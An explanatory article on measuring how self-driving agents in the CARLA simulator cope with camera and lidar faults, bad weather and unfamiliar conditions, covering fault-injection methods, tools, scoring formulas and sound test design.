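# Robustness of self-driving agents to sensor faults and distribution shift in the CARLA simulator

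## What is CARLA, and what is tested when a sensor fails in it?

CARLA (Car Learning to Act) is an open-source simulator that researchers use to train and test self-driving software in virtual towns with streets, traffic, pedestrians and weather. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *CARLA* because few research groups could afford robotic cars, and because some situations, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage. Both reasons also apply to sensor failures, since measuring how often a real car crashes when its camera fails would take hundreds of expensive and dangerous trials in traffic.

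The software under test, called the agent, receives sensor data and drives one simulated car, the ego vehicle. In a robustness test, the agent first drives a set of routes with healthy sensors in familiar conditions, which is called the clean run. It then drives under changed conditions, for example with a blocked lens or in a town it has never seen, and the experimenter compares the results.

The first version of CARLA had two towns, and its only sensors were ordinary colour cameras and pseudo-sensors that returned perfect depth or object labels. Agents can now use far more sensors, so more can fail. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rule page of CARLA's public competition, permits up to eight cameras, four radars and two lidars (which measure distances with laser pulses and return clouds of 3D points), as well as satellite positioning, an inertial sensor and a speedometer.

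### One step of the simulation

CARLA consists of a server and a client. The server simulates the world and renders it with a game engine, Unreal Engine 4. The client passes sensor readings from the server to the agent and sends the agent's steering, throttle and brake commands back.

By default, the server runs as fast as it can without waiting for the client. For precise work, *Synchrony and time-step*, a page of CARLA's official documentation, recommends synchronous mode with a fixed time-step, in which the server computes each step only after the client sends a "tick". If the time-step is 0.05 seconds, for example, each simulated second has twenty steps. The server renders the view from the car's camera and sends the image to the client, which keeps it in a queue. The agent takes the image from the queue, combines it with the car's speed and the next points of the route, and computes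 where the car should go. A controller turns that plan into three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake, which the client sends to the server, followed by the tick. The server then computes the physics in three substeps of about 0.017 seconds each, moving a car that travels at 10 metres per second half a metre down the road, and renders the next image.

An experimenter can imitate a broken camera by altering or withholding the image as it passes from the queue to the agent. This changes only the agent's input, not the simulated world.

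In synchronous mode, simulated time stops while the agent computes, so a slow agent is not penalised and the experimenter has to introduce any image delay deliberately. Without synchronous mode, unintended faults can occur. The documentation warns that camera images usually arrive a couple of frames late, and that data from several sensors may then belong to different moments. *CARLA 0.9.4 release* (marcgpuig and germanros, 2019) describes vehicle control as "sticky" by default, meaning that the last command stays in force until a new one arrives. If the agent software crashes in mid-bend, the car keeps turning. With sticky control switched off, steering, throttle and brake return to zero at every frame and the car eventually rolls to a stop.

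### The agents

The 2017 paper compared the two main designs. The first was a modular stack, with separate parts for perception, planning and control. A network labelled every pixel of the camera image with a class such as road, lane marking or moving object. A planner with hand-written rules then chose the car's next few positions, and a controller steered towards them. The second design was end-to-end. A single network, trained on recordings of human drivers, took the image and an instruction such as "turn left" and produced the driving command directly. The two did about equally well on most tasks. In a modular stack, an engineer can check whether a dirty lens has caused a pedestrian to be labelled as road. With an end-to-end agent, the engineer may be able to inspect only the path it chose, though some recent agents also output detected objects.

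End-to-end agents have since moved ahead on CARLA's hardest public test, if only at a very low level. On its hidden routes Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, report 5.6 points out of 100 for their end-to-end agent, against 1.2 and 3.5 for two earlier modular stacks. Three end-to-end agents recur in current work:

- TransFuser++, which Zimmerlin and colleagues retrained for the newer and harder scenarios, performs sensor fusion: it combines camera images with a lidar point cloud and predicts a path and a target speed.
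- SimLingo, by Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, drives on camera images alone, using a vision-language model of about one billion parameters that can also comment on its driving in words.
- HiP-AD, by Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HiP-AD*, takes images from several cameras and handles perception, prediction of other traffic and planning in one network component.

Each agent's sensors suggest which faults it is vulnerable to. If a camera fails, TransFuser++ still has its lidar and HiP-AD still has its other cameras, but SimLingo has no second kind of sensor.

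A privileged agent reads the true positions of cars, pedestrians and traffic lights from the simulator instead of using sensors, so sensor faults cannot affect it. TransFuser++ and SimLingo learned from demonstrations driven by PDM-Lite, a rule-based privileged agent. Privileged agents also help to separate perception errors from planning errors. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) moved a construction site from the ego vehicle's lane to the opposite one, and their learned privileged agent still planned a swerve around it. The agent had perfect information about the scene, so at least some failures in unfamiliar scenes are not caused by sensors.

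### Faults, corruptions, shifts and attacks

A sensor fault is a defect in a sensor or its data stream, such as a front camera that freezes and keeps delivering the same frame. A corruption is a computed change to an image or point cloud that imitates a fault or bad weather. For example, a blur filter can imitate an out-of-focus lens. Experimenters usually apply corruptions at three or five severity levels. A distribution shift is a difference between training and test conditions, and it can occur even when every sensor works properly. Dosovitskiy and colleagues included such shifts in their first experiments. They trained agents in Town 1 under four kinds of weather, then tested them in Town 2 and under two kinds of weather not used in training.

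The three overlap. For an agent trained only on sharp images, blur is itself a shift. No one can tell from the test alone whether a stormy night is a shift, because that depends on the agent's training data. *WZPlanner* (2026) isolates the effect of weather by replaying the same 76 scenarios on a clear day, in fog at dusk and in a storm at night. But Renz and colleagues randomised the weather in SimLingo's training data, so a storm may well reduce that agent's visibility without being unfamiliar to it.

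Attacks differ from sensor faults because an adversary searches for the change that does the most harm to a particular agent, such as a pattern on a sticker, whereas mud lands on a sensor by chance. Attack experiments can show how bad the outcome may get, but they are little help in estimating how often ordinary dirt leads to a crash.

### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the agent receives a recorded image and outputs a path, and the tester measures how far that path lies from the one the recorded driver took. The agent's output doesn't affect the next image, which also comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the agent drives, and its commands affect what the camera shows next.

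A smear on the lens might make the agent steer slightly to the left, so that the car's heading turns by one degree per second. At 10 metres per second, the car would be 9 centimetres off its line after one second, 35 centimetres after two and 1.4 metres after four, because the offset grows with the square of the time. By then it would be partly in the next lane. An agent with a clean lens would have steered back much earlier, but the smear continues to affect this one. Agents trained by imitation have a further difficulty because their training images come mostly from a car that was in the right place. The further the car drifts, the less the view resembles the training data, and the worse the next command is likely to be. In 2017, Dosovitskiy and colleagues partly addressed this problem by injecting noise while human drivers recorded the training data, so that the data also included examples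 of a car getting back on course. An open-loop test would miss both the drift and its effect on later commands, because every recorded frame shows the car in the middle of its lane, whatever the agent commanded before, and the error never grows beyond the first few centimetres.

Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a case of this kind without any fault. At night, TransFuser++ hits a pedestrian who becomes visible only in the headlights. PDM-Lite, which is given the pedestrian's position, would have braked earlier, so the training data contain hardly any examples of braking that late. They say the agent had likely already left its training distribution. Small speed errors can grow too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, sketch how an agent that drives a little too slowly misses a green light, waits out the red, falls behind schedule and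 runs out of time.

Agents with similar open-loop errors can have very different closed-loop scores. In a table by Tang and colleagues, the end-to-end agents HiP-AD and DiFSD have open-loop errors of 0.69 and 0.70 metres, but HiP-AD scores 86.77 out of 100 in closed loop and DiFSD scores 52.02. Across seven agents, Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between this open-loop error and the closed-loop score (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). Seven agents are too few to rule out a link, but these results suggest that open-loop error is a poor substitute for closed-loop testing.

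NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that checks each planned path for collisions, road edges and progress, does better. Its scores ranked eight agents in nearly the same order as closed-loop driving did, with a correlation of 0.90. All eight had working sensors, though, so this result doesn't show whether the scores would also reflect how much a sensor fault worsens driving.

### Routes and scores

Closed-loop tests in CARLA use fixed sets of routes. Longest6 has 36 long routes. In the current version, Longest6 v2, they average about 1.5 kilometres and run through six towns, with fast traffic and seven types of staged danger, according to *CLEAR* (2026). *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 scenarios such as a door opening into the lane. At 10 metres per second, such a route lasts 15 seconds, which leaves a slow drift little time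 to build up. Zimmerlin and colleagues point out that agents on Bench2Drive have seen the test towns in training. This makes it a weak test of unfamiliar places but helps when testing sensor faults, because the fault is then the main thing that is new.

The CARLA Leaderboard is the public competition, which tests agents on hidden routes on the organisers' server. Version 2.0 added far harder scenarios and much longer routes, and its 20 validation routes average 12.4 kilometres. Renz and colleagues note that TransFuser, the predecessor of TransFuser++, scored 66.32 points on version 1.0 but only 0.58 on version 2.0 without retraining.

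Four metrics appear in nearly all of this work. Route completion is the percentage of the route that the agent covers before the run ends. On the Leaderboard, reasons for ending a run early include straying more than 30 metres from the route and doing nothing for 180 simulated seconds. The infraction score starts at 1 and falls with each collision or traffic offence. The driving score is the product of the two, from 0 to 100, averaged over all routes. A sensor fault can lower it by making the agent stop, which reduces route completion, or by causing infractions if the agent keeps driving. The success rate is a stricter metric, defined on Bench2Drive as the share of routes on which the agent reaches the destination in time without any infractions.

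How much the infraction score falls depends on the version of the rules. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiply together one factor per infraction. Version 2.1 instead computes the score as 1 / (1 + sum of the infraction coefficients).

| Infraction | Versions 1.0 and 2.0: multiply by | Version 2.1: add to the sum |
|---|---|---|
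| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Suppose an agent completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light. Under versions 1.0 and 2.0, its infraction score is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 and its driving score is 80 × 0.42 = 33.6. Under version 2.1, its infraction score is 1 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 0.476 and its driving score is 38.1. If a lens fault then causes a second collision with a vehicle, the driving score falls by 40% to 20.2 under the older formula and by 25% to 28.6 under the newer one, although the driving is the same. CARLA's organisers changed the formula in March 2025, after entrants had learned to gain points by stopping early, and they advise against comparing scores across the two versions.

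Bench2Drive still multiplies the factors, so the example also scores 33.6 there, and the route counts as a failure in the success rate. Its original rules also multiplied the score by 0.70 for driving too slowly, but most recent papers leave speed out of the driving score and report it separately. Wang and colleagues report that one agent, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.89 with the speed penalty and 73.86 under the newer protocol, which also relaxes the time limit.

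Under the newer protocol, the three agents have similar clean-run scores. Gerstenecker and colleagues list 84.21 for TransFuser++, 85.07 for SimLingo and 86.77 for HiP-AD, compared with 97.02 for PDM-Lite. The best score in the public *Bench2Drive* table was 89.07 in June 2026. Hydra-NeXt's score differs by eight points between protocols, more than three times the gap between TransFuser++ and HiP-AD, so a score under a fault should be compared with a clean run scored by the same rules.

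## How are sensor faults and bad weather produced in the simulator?

A fault can enter a CARLA test through the rendered world, the sensor data or the output of the perception module. Rain and fog usually enter through the rendered world, because the server draws them before the camera takes its picture. Lens dirt and missing lidar points are usually added by a script that changes the sensor data after the server sends it and before the agent reads it. In a modular stack, a script can also change the perception module's output by deleting a pedestrian from the list of detected objects or adding a car that does not exist.

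The best place to introduce a fault or bad weather depends on the question. Suppose a pedestrian is 40 metres away in fog and a car is 10 metres away. If the server renders the fog, the pedestrian fades more than the car, as in reality. A script that lightens the finished image fades both equally. Deleting the pedestrian from the object list tests how the planner behaves once perception has missed someone, but not how thick the fog must be before that happens.

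In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) injected six kinds of error into the perception output: missed detections, phantom objects, blind regions, linear drift, angular drift and latency. They ran 18,356 simulations of an intersection without traffic lights in an open-source traffic simulator, about half of them with an injected error. Every kind except linear drift significantly raised the odds of a collision, and linear drift still reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle. The method works with any sensors, but it needs a perception output that the planner uses, and an end-to-end agent may not have one. A script could inject the same errors into the object data of a privileged agent.

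### Weather in the rendered world

A script can set CARLA's weather with a single command, for example by setting cloudiness to 80, rain to 30 and the sun to 70 degrees above the horizon. CARLA's *Python API reference* lists scales from 0 to 100 for clouds, rain, puddles, wind, fog density and wetness. The sun's altitude runs from −90 degrees at midnight to 90 at midday. CARLA also has ready-made combinations such as "HardRainNoon", and its Unreal Engine 5 version has a dust-storm setting.

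The weather settings are independent, so heavy rain falls on a dry road unless the script also adds puddles and wetness. Puddles always form in the same spots. According to CARLA's *1st. World and client*, street lights come on automatically at night but vehicle lights do not. Unless the script turns vehicle lights on, the agent drives among unlit cars, which is harder than ordinary night driving.

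CARLA's weather changes only the camera images. It does not affect lidar or physics, so a car brakes as well on a flooded road as on a dry one unless the experimenter also changes the vehicle's physics settings. The *Python API reference* states that weather affects only the ordinary colour camera, and the current code is consistent with this. In *RayCastLidar.cpp* (2026), the source file for CARLA's standard lidar, the strength of a return depends only on distance and a fixed attenuation rate. CARLA's 2026 weather code keeps a separate rain effect for each camera sensor.

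In a CARLA rainstorm, TransFuser++ receives rainy images but a clear-weather lidar point cloud. If it performs better than a camera-only agent, part of the reason may be that the simulated rain doesn't affect its lidar. Simulated fog is also hard to compare with real fog, because CARLA's fog density scale has no stated equivalent in metres of visibility.

The server can also alter the picture through the camera's own settings. CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists settings including exposure, motion blur, lens flare, chromatic aberration (coloured fringes around objects) and lens distortion. Several effects, including grain, darkened corners and automatic exposure, are on by default, so even a clean run does not use perfect images. The default exposure compensation is +0.75 on Linux and 0 on Windows, and each added unit doubles the brightness. The same camera therefore produces images about 1.7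 times brighter on Linux, so an agent trained on one system and tested on the other faces a small unintended shift.

### Altering one image

For most other camera faults, experimenters intercept the image. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, did this with an agent that receives one front-camera image of 384 × 160 pixels and the car's speed. Their procedure has three steps, which a script repeats at every step of the simulation:

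1. **Acquire.** The script takes the new image, an array with three colour values from 0 to 255 for each pixel.
2. **Alter.** A function changes the array, for example by setting 200 of its 61,440 pixels to black.
3. **Pass on.** The agent receives the altered array with the correct speed and plans its path as usual.

The simulator still scores collisions from the true positions of all objects.

The experimenter has to decide which parts of a simulated fault stay the same from frame to frame. Dead pixels stay in place for the whole drive, while electronic noise changes with every frame. If the script picks 200 new dead pixels for each frame, it simulates flicker, and an agent may respond to flicker quite differently than to fixed dead pixels.

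"Camera failure" can refer to three different tests, in which the script sends a black image, repeats the last good one or sends nothing. A black image is still valid input, and the agent will compute a path from it. A repeated image may look normal. If no image arrives, an agent that waits for each one will stop responding unless its developers have set a time limit.

### Camera faults, part by part

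Ceccarelli and Secci compiled their catalogue using failure modes and effects analysis, a standard engineering method for identifying how each part of a device can fail and what would follow. They divided the camera into lens, body, Bayer filter, image sensor and image processor, and found 26 failure modes.

The Bayer filter is a mosaic of tiny colour filters that covers an image sensor, because the sensor's cells measure only brightness. Each block of four has two green filters, one red and one blue. The image processor then estimates the two missing colours at each pixel, a step called demosaicing.

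| Camera part | What can go wrong | What the image looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | Faulty shutter or iris | Too dark or too bright, up to fully black or white |
| Lens | Poor focus, broken vibration reduction | Blurred |
| Lens | Scratches, dirt, raindrops, flare | Lines, patches or coloured spots over the scene |
| Lens and body | Condensation, ice, water, salt, sand, heat, wind | Halos or a covering layer; no image if the electronics fail |
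| Body | Electrical overload | Usually no image |
| Bayer filter | Filter not working | Wrong colours |
| Image sensor | Dead pixels, dust, banding, damage from a lidar's laser | Black dots, soft shadows, stripes or bright lines |
| Image processor | Missing noise reduction, sharpening or demosaicing | Grain, soft edges or a greenish mosaic |
| Image processor | Missing lens or colour correction | Bent shapes or coloured fringes |
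| Image processor | No response | No image |

The method normally also rates each failure by probability and severity, but Ceccarelli and Secci left these ratings out because they found no data to make them credible. Their catalogue lists possible failures without their frequencies, so an average over all of them would not estimate risk on the road.

Code written for the study produces 15 kinds of alteration in 130 configurations. Most of the alterations are simple arithmetic. In the formulas below, I(p) is the original value of one colour at pixel p, and I′(p) is the altered value. Results below 0 are set to 0, and results above 255 are set to 255.

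**Brightness:** I′(p) = b · I(p)

A factor b of 1 leaves the image unchanged, and 0 turns it black. With b = 1.5, a pixel value of 100 becomes 150, but 180 and 240 both become 255, the maximum. A pale lane marking on sunlit concrete can therefore vanish, and no later correction can recover it. Darkening is less realistic, because multiplying the finished image by 0.3 also darkens the sensor's electronic noise. When a real iris sticks nearly shut, little light reaches the sensor and the noise becomes more prominent.

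**Gaussian noise:** I′(p) = I(p) + n(p), where n(p) is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

With σ = 25, about two thirds of the pixels that had the value 100 end up between 75 and 125. The effect of a given σ depends on the scale of the pixel values. Ceccarelli and Secci used σ from 0.2, which they call very low noise, to 5, which they call excessive. Neither common scale fits these descriptions, because a σ of 5 would be barely visible on a scale from 0 to 255, and even 0.2 would be strong on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone repeating the test would do better to use their published code than to rely on the numbers alone.

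**Occlusion:** I′(p) = (1 − m(p)) · I(p) + m(p) · D(p)

Here D is a picture of the dirt, and m is its opacity, from 0 (clear) to 1 (fully opaque). If the dirt is dark mud with a value of 40 and an opacity of 0.8, a bright pixel of 200 becomes 72 and a dark one of 50 becomes 42, so the contrast between them shrinks from 150 to 30. Ceccarelli and Secci used the same approach for scratches, dirt, ice, condensation and raindrops, with several overlay pictures for each.

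The choice of overlay picture can greatly affect the result. When five different rain pictures were laid over real street photographs, the average precision of one object detector, ResNet50, ranged from 21% to 87%, compared with 88% on clean photographs. A single score for "rain on the lens" therefore depends as much on the picture as on the detector. An overlay also leaves out some effects of a real camera. A real drop bends light and distorts the scene behind it, and when mud covers half the lens, automatic exposure may brighten the other half of the image.

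**Blur:** I′(p) is the average of all pixels in a square of k × k around p

With k = 12, a white line one pixel wide on a black road becomes a band 12 pixels wide with a pixel value of only 21. Twelve pixels are 3% of the width of a 384-pixel image but less than 1% of a 1,600-pixel one, so the same setting is a much stronger fault for an agent that uses smaller images.

To simulate a failed Bayer filter, Ceccarelli and Secci converted the image to grey by weighting red, green and blue by 0.2989, 0.5870 and 0.1140. A pure red traffic light then has a brightness of 76 out of 255 and a pure green one 150, so an agent has to tell them apart by brightness and position.

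### Lidar faults

A lidar reading is a list of points, each with three coordinates and an intensity, so faults delete, move or add points. The examples in this table assume CARLA's default lidar, which has 32 lasers spread vertically over 40 degrees.

| Fault | Change to the point cloud | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost points | Delete each point with probability q | With q = 0.5, about half remain |
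| Fewer beams | Delete all points from some lasers | Without every second laser, the vertical gap between beams at 20 m grows from 0.45 m to 0.90 m |
| Blocked sector | Delete all points within a range of horizontal angles | A 30-degree sector hides a strip about 10 m wide at 20 m |
| Range noise | Move each point along its ray by a random distance with standard deviation σ | With σ = 0.1 m, a flat wall becomes a layer about 0.4 m thick |
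| False returns | Add points where there is no object | Fog droplets appear as an obstacle just ahead |
| Misalignment | Rotate and shift the whole cloud: p′ = Rp + t | A rotation of 1 degree moves a car at 50 m sideways by 0.87 m |

In the last row, R is a rotation and t is a shift. An experimenter can also produce misalignment by mounting the sensor at a slightly wrong angle without correcting the position that the agent assumes.

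The percentage of points lost from a point cloud doesn't fully describe a fault, because the effect also depends on where the points are lost. If half the points are lost evenly, the remaining cloud can be nearly as useful as the full one, since a car 15 metres away still returns many points, but losing the same number from one sector can hide the car completely.

CARLA's lidar has built-in settings for the number of lasers, random point loss and range noise. The *Sensors reference* gives a default loss rate of 0.45, so a lidar with default settings loses almost half its points even without an injected fault. Range noise is zero by default, and the angles are always exact. Simulating false returns or a blocked sector at a chosen position requires a custom script.

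The other sensors have simpler settings. Satellite positioning and the gyroscope, which measures rotation, can each have a constant offset and random noise. The accelerometer can have only random noise. All of these are zero by default, and the radar has no noise setting.

### How lidar returns fade with distance

CARLA computes the intensity of each return as

P(d) = exp(−αd)

where d is the distance in metres and α is the attenuation rate. With α = 0.02 per metre, the intensity is 82% at 10 metres, 37% at 50 metres and 14% at 100 metres. It is tempting to read these figures as the share of points that survive, but by default CARLA keeps many more.

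Two further settings make the chance of losing a point depend on its intensity, P. By default, CARLA keeps every point with an intensity above 0.8. Below that, the chance of losing a point rises linearly to 40% at zero intensity, so the chance of keeping it is 0.6 + 0.5P. The share of points kept equals P only if the experimenter sets both values to 1.

| Distance | Intensity with α = 0.02 | Points kept, default settings | Points kept, both settings at 1 |
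|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 82% | 100% | 82% |
| 50 m | 37% | 78% | 37% |
| 100 m | 14% | 67% | 14% |

These shares exclude the random loss of 45%. With CARLA's default α of 0.004 and default range of 10 metres, the intensity never falls below 96%, so attenuation removes no points.

*Quantifying Automotive Lidar System Uncertainty in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes a more physically realistic lidar model that runs on top of CARLA. Laser light crosses the fog twice, on its way out and back, so the fraction that remains is exp(−2αd), where α is the fog's attenuation coefficient and d is the distance to the object. For fog with a visibility of 100 metres, α is 0.039 per metre, which leaves 2% of the light from an object at 50 metres. CARLA's own formula, exp(−αd), would give 14% with the same α, so an experimenter who takes a fog coefficient from the literature has to double it before using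 it in CARLA.

The model also includes the angle at which the beam hits a surface and how much light the surface reflects. A white car may reflect 80% and a black one 4%, a difference that CARLA's standard lidar does not model. The program then adds false returns from droplets and discards every point too weak for the sensor to register.

Unlike random loss, this cut-off means a lidar can lose most of its light and still register a nearby car in full, until the signal drops below the threshold and the points disappear together. Tests of real lidars in a fog chamber support this. With a target at 23 metres, the number of detected points stopped rising once visibility exceeded 40 metres. If α is inversely proportional to visibility, exp(−αd) is only about 10% at 40 metres' visibility. Treating the formula as a survival rate would therefore delete about 90% of the points, although the real sensors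 returned about as many as they would in thinner fog.

The evidence is weaker for other weather. In artificial rain above 100 millimetres per hour, one real lidar kept nearly all its points and another kept only about 40%, possibly because water ran down its window. There were no real measurements to compare with for snow, dust and smog. The study counted points on a parked target car and did not test a driving agent, so it shows how to make a more realistic point cloud but not how that affects driving.

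### Faults that these methods imitate badly

Most corruption code treats each frame separately, but many real faults last for many frames. If a script drops 10% of camera frames at random, at 20 frames per second, gaps rarely last more than a tenth of a second. A loose connector that cuts out for one second in every ten also loses 10% of frames, but a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 10 metres without camera images each time. Readers can't tell these two faults apart if a test report gives only the percentage.

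Nascimento and colleagues divide faults into permanent, transient (such as a single flipped bit) and intermittent (such as a lidar connection that fails only at certain temperatures). A script can imitate an intermittent fault by switching between a working and a failed state with a fixed probability at each frame. If the chance of recovery is 2% per frame, a failure lasts 50 frames on average, or 2.5 seconds at 20 frames per second. Realistic probabilities have to come from real vehicles, and some of the work that Nascimento and colleagues review learns such error patterns from production data.

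Faults that develop slowly are another gap, such as a lens misting up over several minutes or a sensor mount loosening over weeks. CARLA's offsets for the gyroscope and satellite receiver are constant, so simulating a drifting offset requires extra code. Bench2Drive's routes are also far too short for such faults to build up.

Perhaps the most serious gap concerns faults that affect several sensors together. Real fog degrades both camera and lidar, a pothole can misalign both, and a power failure can switch both off. To simulate fog consistently in CARLA, an experimenter has to set the fog density for the camera and then alter the lidar point cloud to match. Without the second step, a fusion agent can still rely on clean lidar data, and the test will overstate the benefit of fusion.

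CARLA also omits some timing errors. A real lidar that turns ten times per second takes a tenth of a second to complete a sweep, and a car travelling at 10 metres per second moves one metre in that time. The car's software has to correct for the distortion this causes and may do so badly. CARLA freezes the world while it computes each lidar reading, so this distortion does not arise within a reading.

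### Fault-injection tools

Researchers can write most of these corruptions in a few lines, but ready-made tools make tests easier to repeat. One of the first for CARLA was AVFI, which Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *AVFI*, built to inject four classes of fault:

- data faults, such as altered camera images, lidar readings or positions;
- hardware faults, such as flipped or stuck bits in processors, sensors or networks;
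- timing faults, in which data arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all;
- machine-learning faults, such as noise in the weights of the driving network.

AVFI can also delay the agent's commands after it has made its decision, which can expose a weakness that image corruptions alone would not reveal. Jha and colleagues used 15 frames per second, so a 30-frame delay makes the car respond two seconds late. At 10 metres per second, it would travel 20 metres before it began to brake.

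CarFASE, a later open-source tool by Maleki, Farooqui and Sangchoolie, injects faults and attacks in CARLA. They demonstrated it on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, by changing the brightness of camera images and adding salt-and-pepper noise (scattered white and black pixels) in a braking scenario. Ceccarelli and Secci's Python library covers more kinds of camera fault and works on any image, so a CARLA user can call it at the "alter" step.

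*Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli, 2022) injects faults inside the agent using PyTorchFI, a tool that changes values in a neural network while it runs. In one setting, the tool replaces the output of a random neuron in each convolutional layer with a random number. This imitates defective software or computing hardware. The camera image stays intact, so the results are weak evidence of how the agent would cope with a defective sensor.

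PerturbationDrive has the widest range of image changes. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) collects 38 kinds of image change from the literature, sorts them into eight groups, and uses 32 in its tests. The first release of PerturbationDrive connects to the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators but not to CARLA. Its image functions also work on their own, so a CARLA user could apply them by writing the connection.

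Lambertenghi and colleagues set the severity levels by eye. They strengthened each corruption until they could no longer understand the scene, took the last recognisable level as the maximum and divided the range below it into five equal steps. Level 3 blur and level 3 noise are therefore not necessarily equally harmful to an agent or equally likely on the road. They also excluded rotated images, because a strong rotation leaves no valid driving command. This is sensible for an upside-down image, but it also excludes faults that a human driver would hardly notice in the image, such as a two-degree camera tilt caused by a minor bump.

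## How is the loss of driving performance measured?

Experimenters measure the effect of a sensor fault by comparing the scores of a run with the fault and a run without it. The scores can also differ because of a change in simulator version, different traffic behavior, or chance. Most of the work in a sound test is ruling out these other causes.

### The test, step by step

To measure how much a blurred camera worsens an agent's driving, a team keeps the agent's weights, its controller, the CARLA version and the benchmark version the same in the runs with and without blur. Otherwise, the effect of an update between the two runs would look like an effect of the blur. *ROSE-Drive* (2026), for example, lists its comparison scores separately for versions 0.0.3 and 0.0.4 of Bench2Drive.

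The team then makes its own clean runs instead of copying a published score. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) submitted the released version of an agent called InterFuser to the CARLA Leaderboard, where it reached less than half of its published score. Comparing a blurred run with the published score would have wrongly attributed most of that gap to the blur. Clean runs also reveal failures unrelated to sensors. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed a vending machine partly in the lane, leaving enough room to pass. SimLingo hit it in all 36 runs, and so did the privileged agent PDM-Lite. Without a clean baseline, a blur test on this scene would wrongly attribute 36 collisions to the blur.

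Next, the team repeats the same routes with blur alone, because adding noise at the same time would hide which of the two lowered performance. It tests several severity levels, since a weak blur may affect no agent and a strong one may make them all fail. Several levels also show whether performance declines steadily or drops sharply at some point. If an agent was trained on corrupted images, some levels should lie outside the training range, or the test may only measure how well the agent handles corruption it has already been trained on. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (2026) follows this practice with a camera and lidar agent. Its test routes never appear in training, each corruption lasts for the whole route, and some tests exceed the training severities.

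The team repeats every condition with several seeds. A seed is the starting number for the simulator's random choices, such as where other cars appear. With only one seed, lucky or unlucky traffic can look like an effect of the fault.

Before the first run, the team also decides what to do when the software crashes. According to the documentation of LEAD, the project behind the driving agent TFv6, roughly one in ten attempts to start CARLA may fail. Crashes can also end a run that has already begun. In one evaluation in *MOVER* (2026), 22 of 220 routes were unsuccessful, and two runs ended because the software terminated. If a team repeats clean runs that crash but counts faulty runs that crash as failures, it exaggerates the effect of the fault.

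Finally, the team reports the drop in performance with its uncertainty, because a loss of 3 points is evidence of harm if the uncertainty is ±2 points but not if it is ±10.

### Absolute and relative drop

If M is the metric, such as the driving score or the success rate, then

absolute drop = M(clean) − M(fault)

relative drop = 100 × (M(clean) − M(fault)) / M(clean)

A fall from 80 to 60 is an absolute drop of 20 points and a relative drop of 25%. Some papers reverse the sign. *BLUE* (2026), for example, subtracts the score under familiar conditions from the score under unfamiliar ones, so a loss is negative.

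The relative drop in performance can make a weak agent look more robust than it is. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested agents on pairs of familiar and altered routes. It changed the scene rather than the sensors, but the relative drop is calculated the same way. TCP is an older agent with one front camera.

| Agent and metric | Familiar | Altered | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
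|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP, driving score | 24.7 | 24.5 | 0.2 | 0.8% |
| SimLingo, driving score | 82.6 | 71.7 | 10.9 | 13.2% |
| TCP, success rate | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| HiP-AD, success rate | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |

SimLingo's relative drop in driving score is about sixteen times TCP's, but SimLingo still scores nearly three times as much as TCP on the altered routes. TCP's score was already so low on the unaltered routes that it could not fall much further, and neither the relative nor the absolute drop shows this. TCP and HiP-AD have almost the same relative drop in success rate, although HiP-AD lost nearly twice as many routes and still had a much higher success rate. A fault study should therefore report the clean and faulty scores alongside any drop.

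On long routes, the driving score can rise when a fault makes an agent stop early. Gerstenecker and colleagues note in their PlanT 2.0 paper that, at a constant rate of infractions, the score may fall as route completion increases. For example, an agent that hits one vehicle every 2 kilometres on a 10-kilometre route scores 100 × 0.60⁵ = 7.8 points under the older CARLA formula. If a fault freezes it after 4 kilometres, it has hit only two vehicles and scores 40 × 0.60² = 14.4, nearly twice as much. Under the Leaderboard 2.1 formula, the full route earns 22.2 points and the shortened one 16.7, so the fault lowers the score. On Bench2Drive's short routes, agents rarely have enough collisions for an early stop to raise the score.

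### Violations per kilometre and time to violation

A driving score does not show how soon a fault becomes dangerous. Jha and colleagues, who built the fault-injection tool AVFI, used two measures that come closer:

violations per kilometre = number of traffic violations / kilometres driven

time to violation = time of the first violation − time at which the fault began

The violation rate is the number of violations per kilometre, which include leaving the lane, driving on the kerb and collisions. Accidents per kilometre counts only collisions. An agent that commits 2 violations in 10 kilometres has a violation rate of 0.2. If it commits 6 in 4 kilometres with a faulty camera, its rate is 1.5. Time to violation is the time between the start of a fault and the next violation. If the camera freezes 30 seconds into a drive and the car leaves its lane at 34 seconds, the time to violation is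 4 seconds. At 10 metres per second, the car covers 40 metres in that time, so any system meant to detect the frozen camera and stop the car must do so within that distance.

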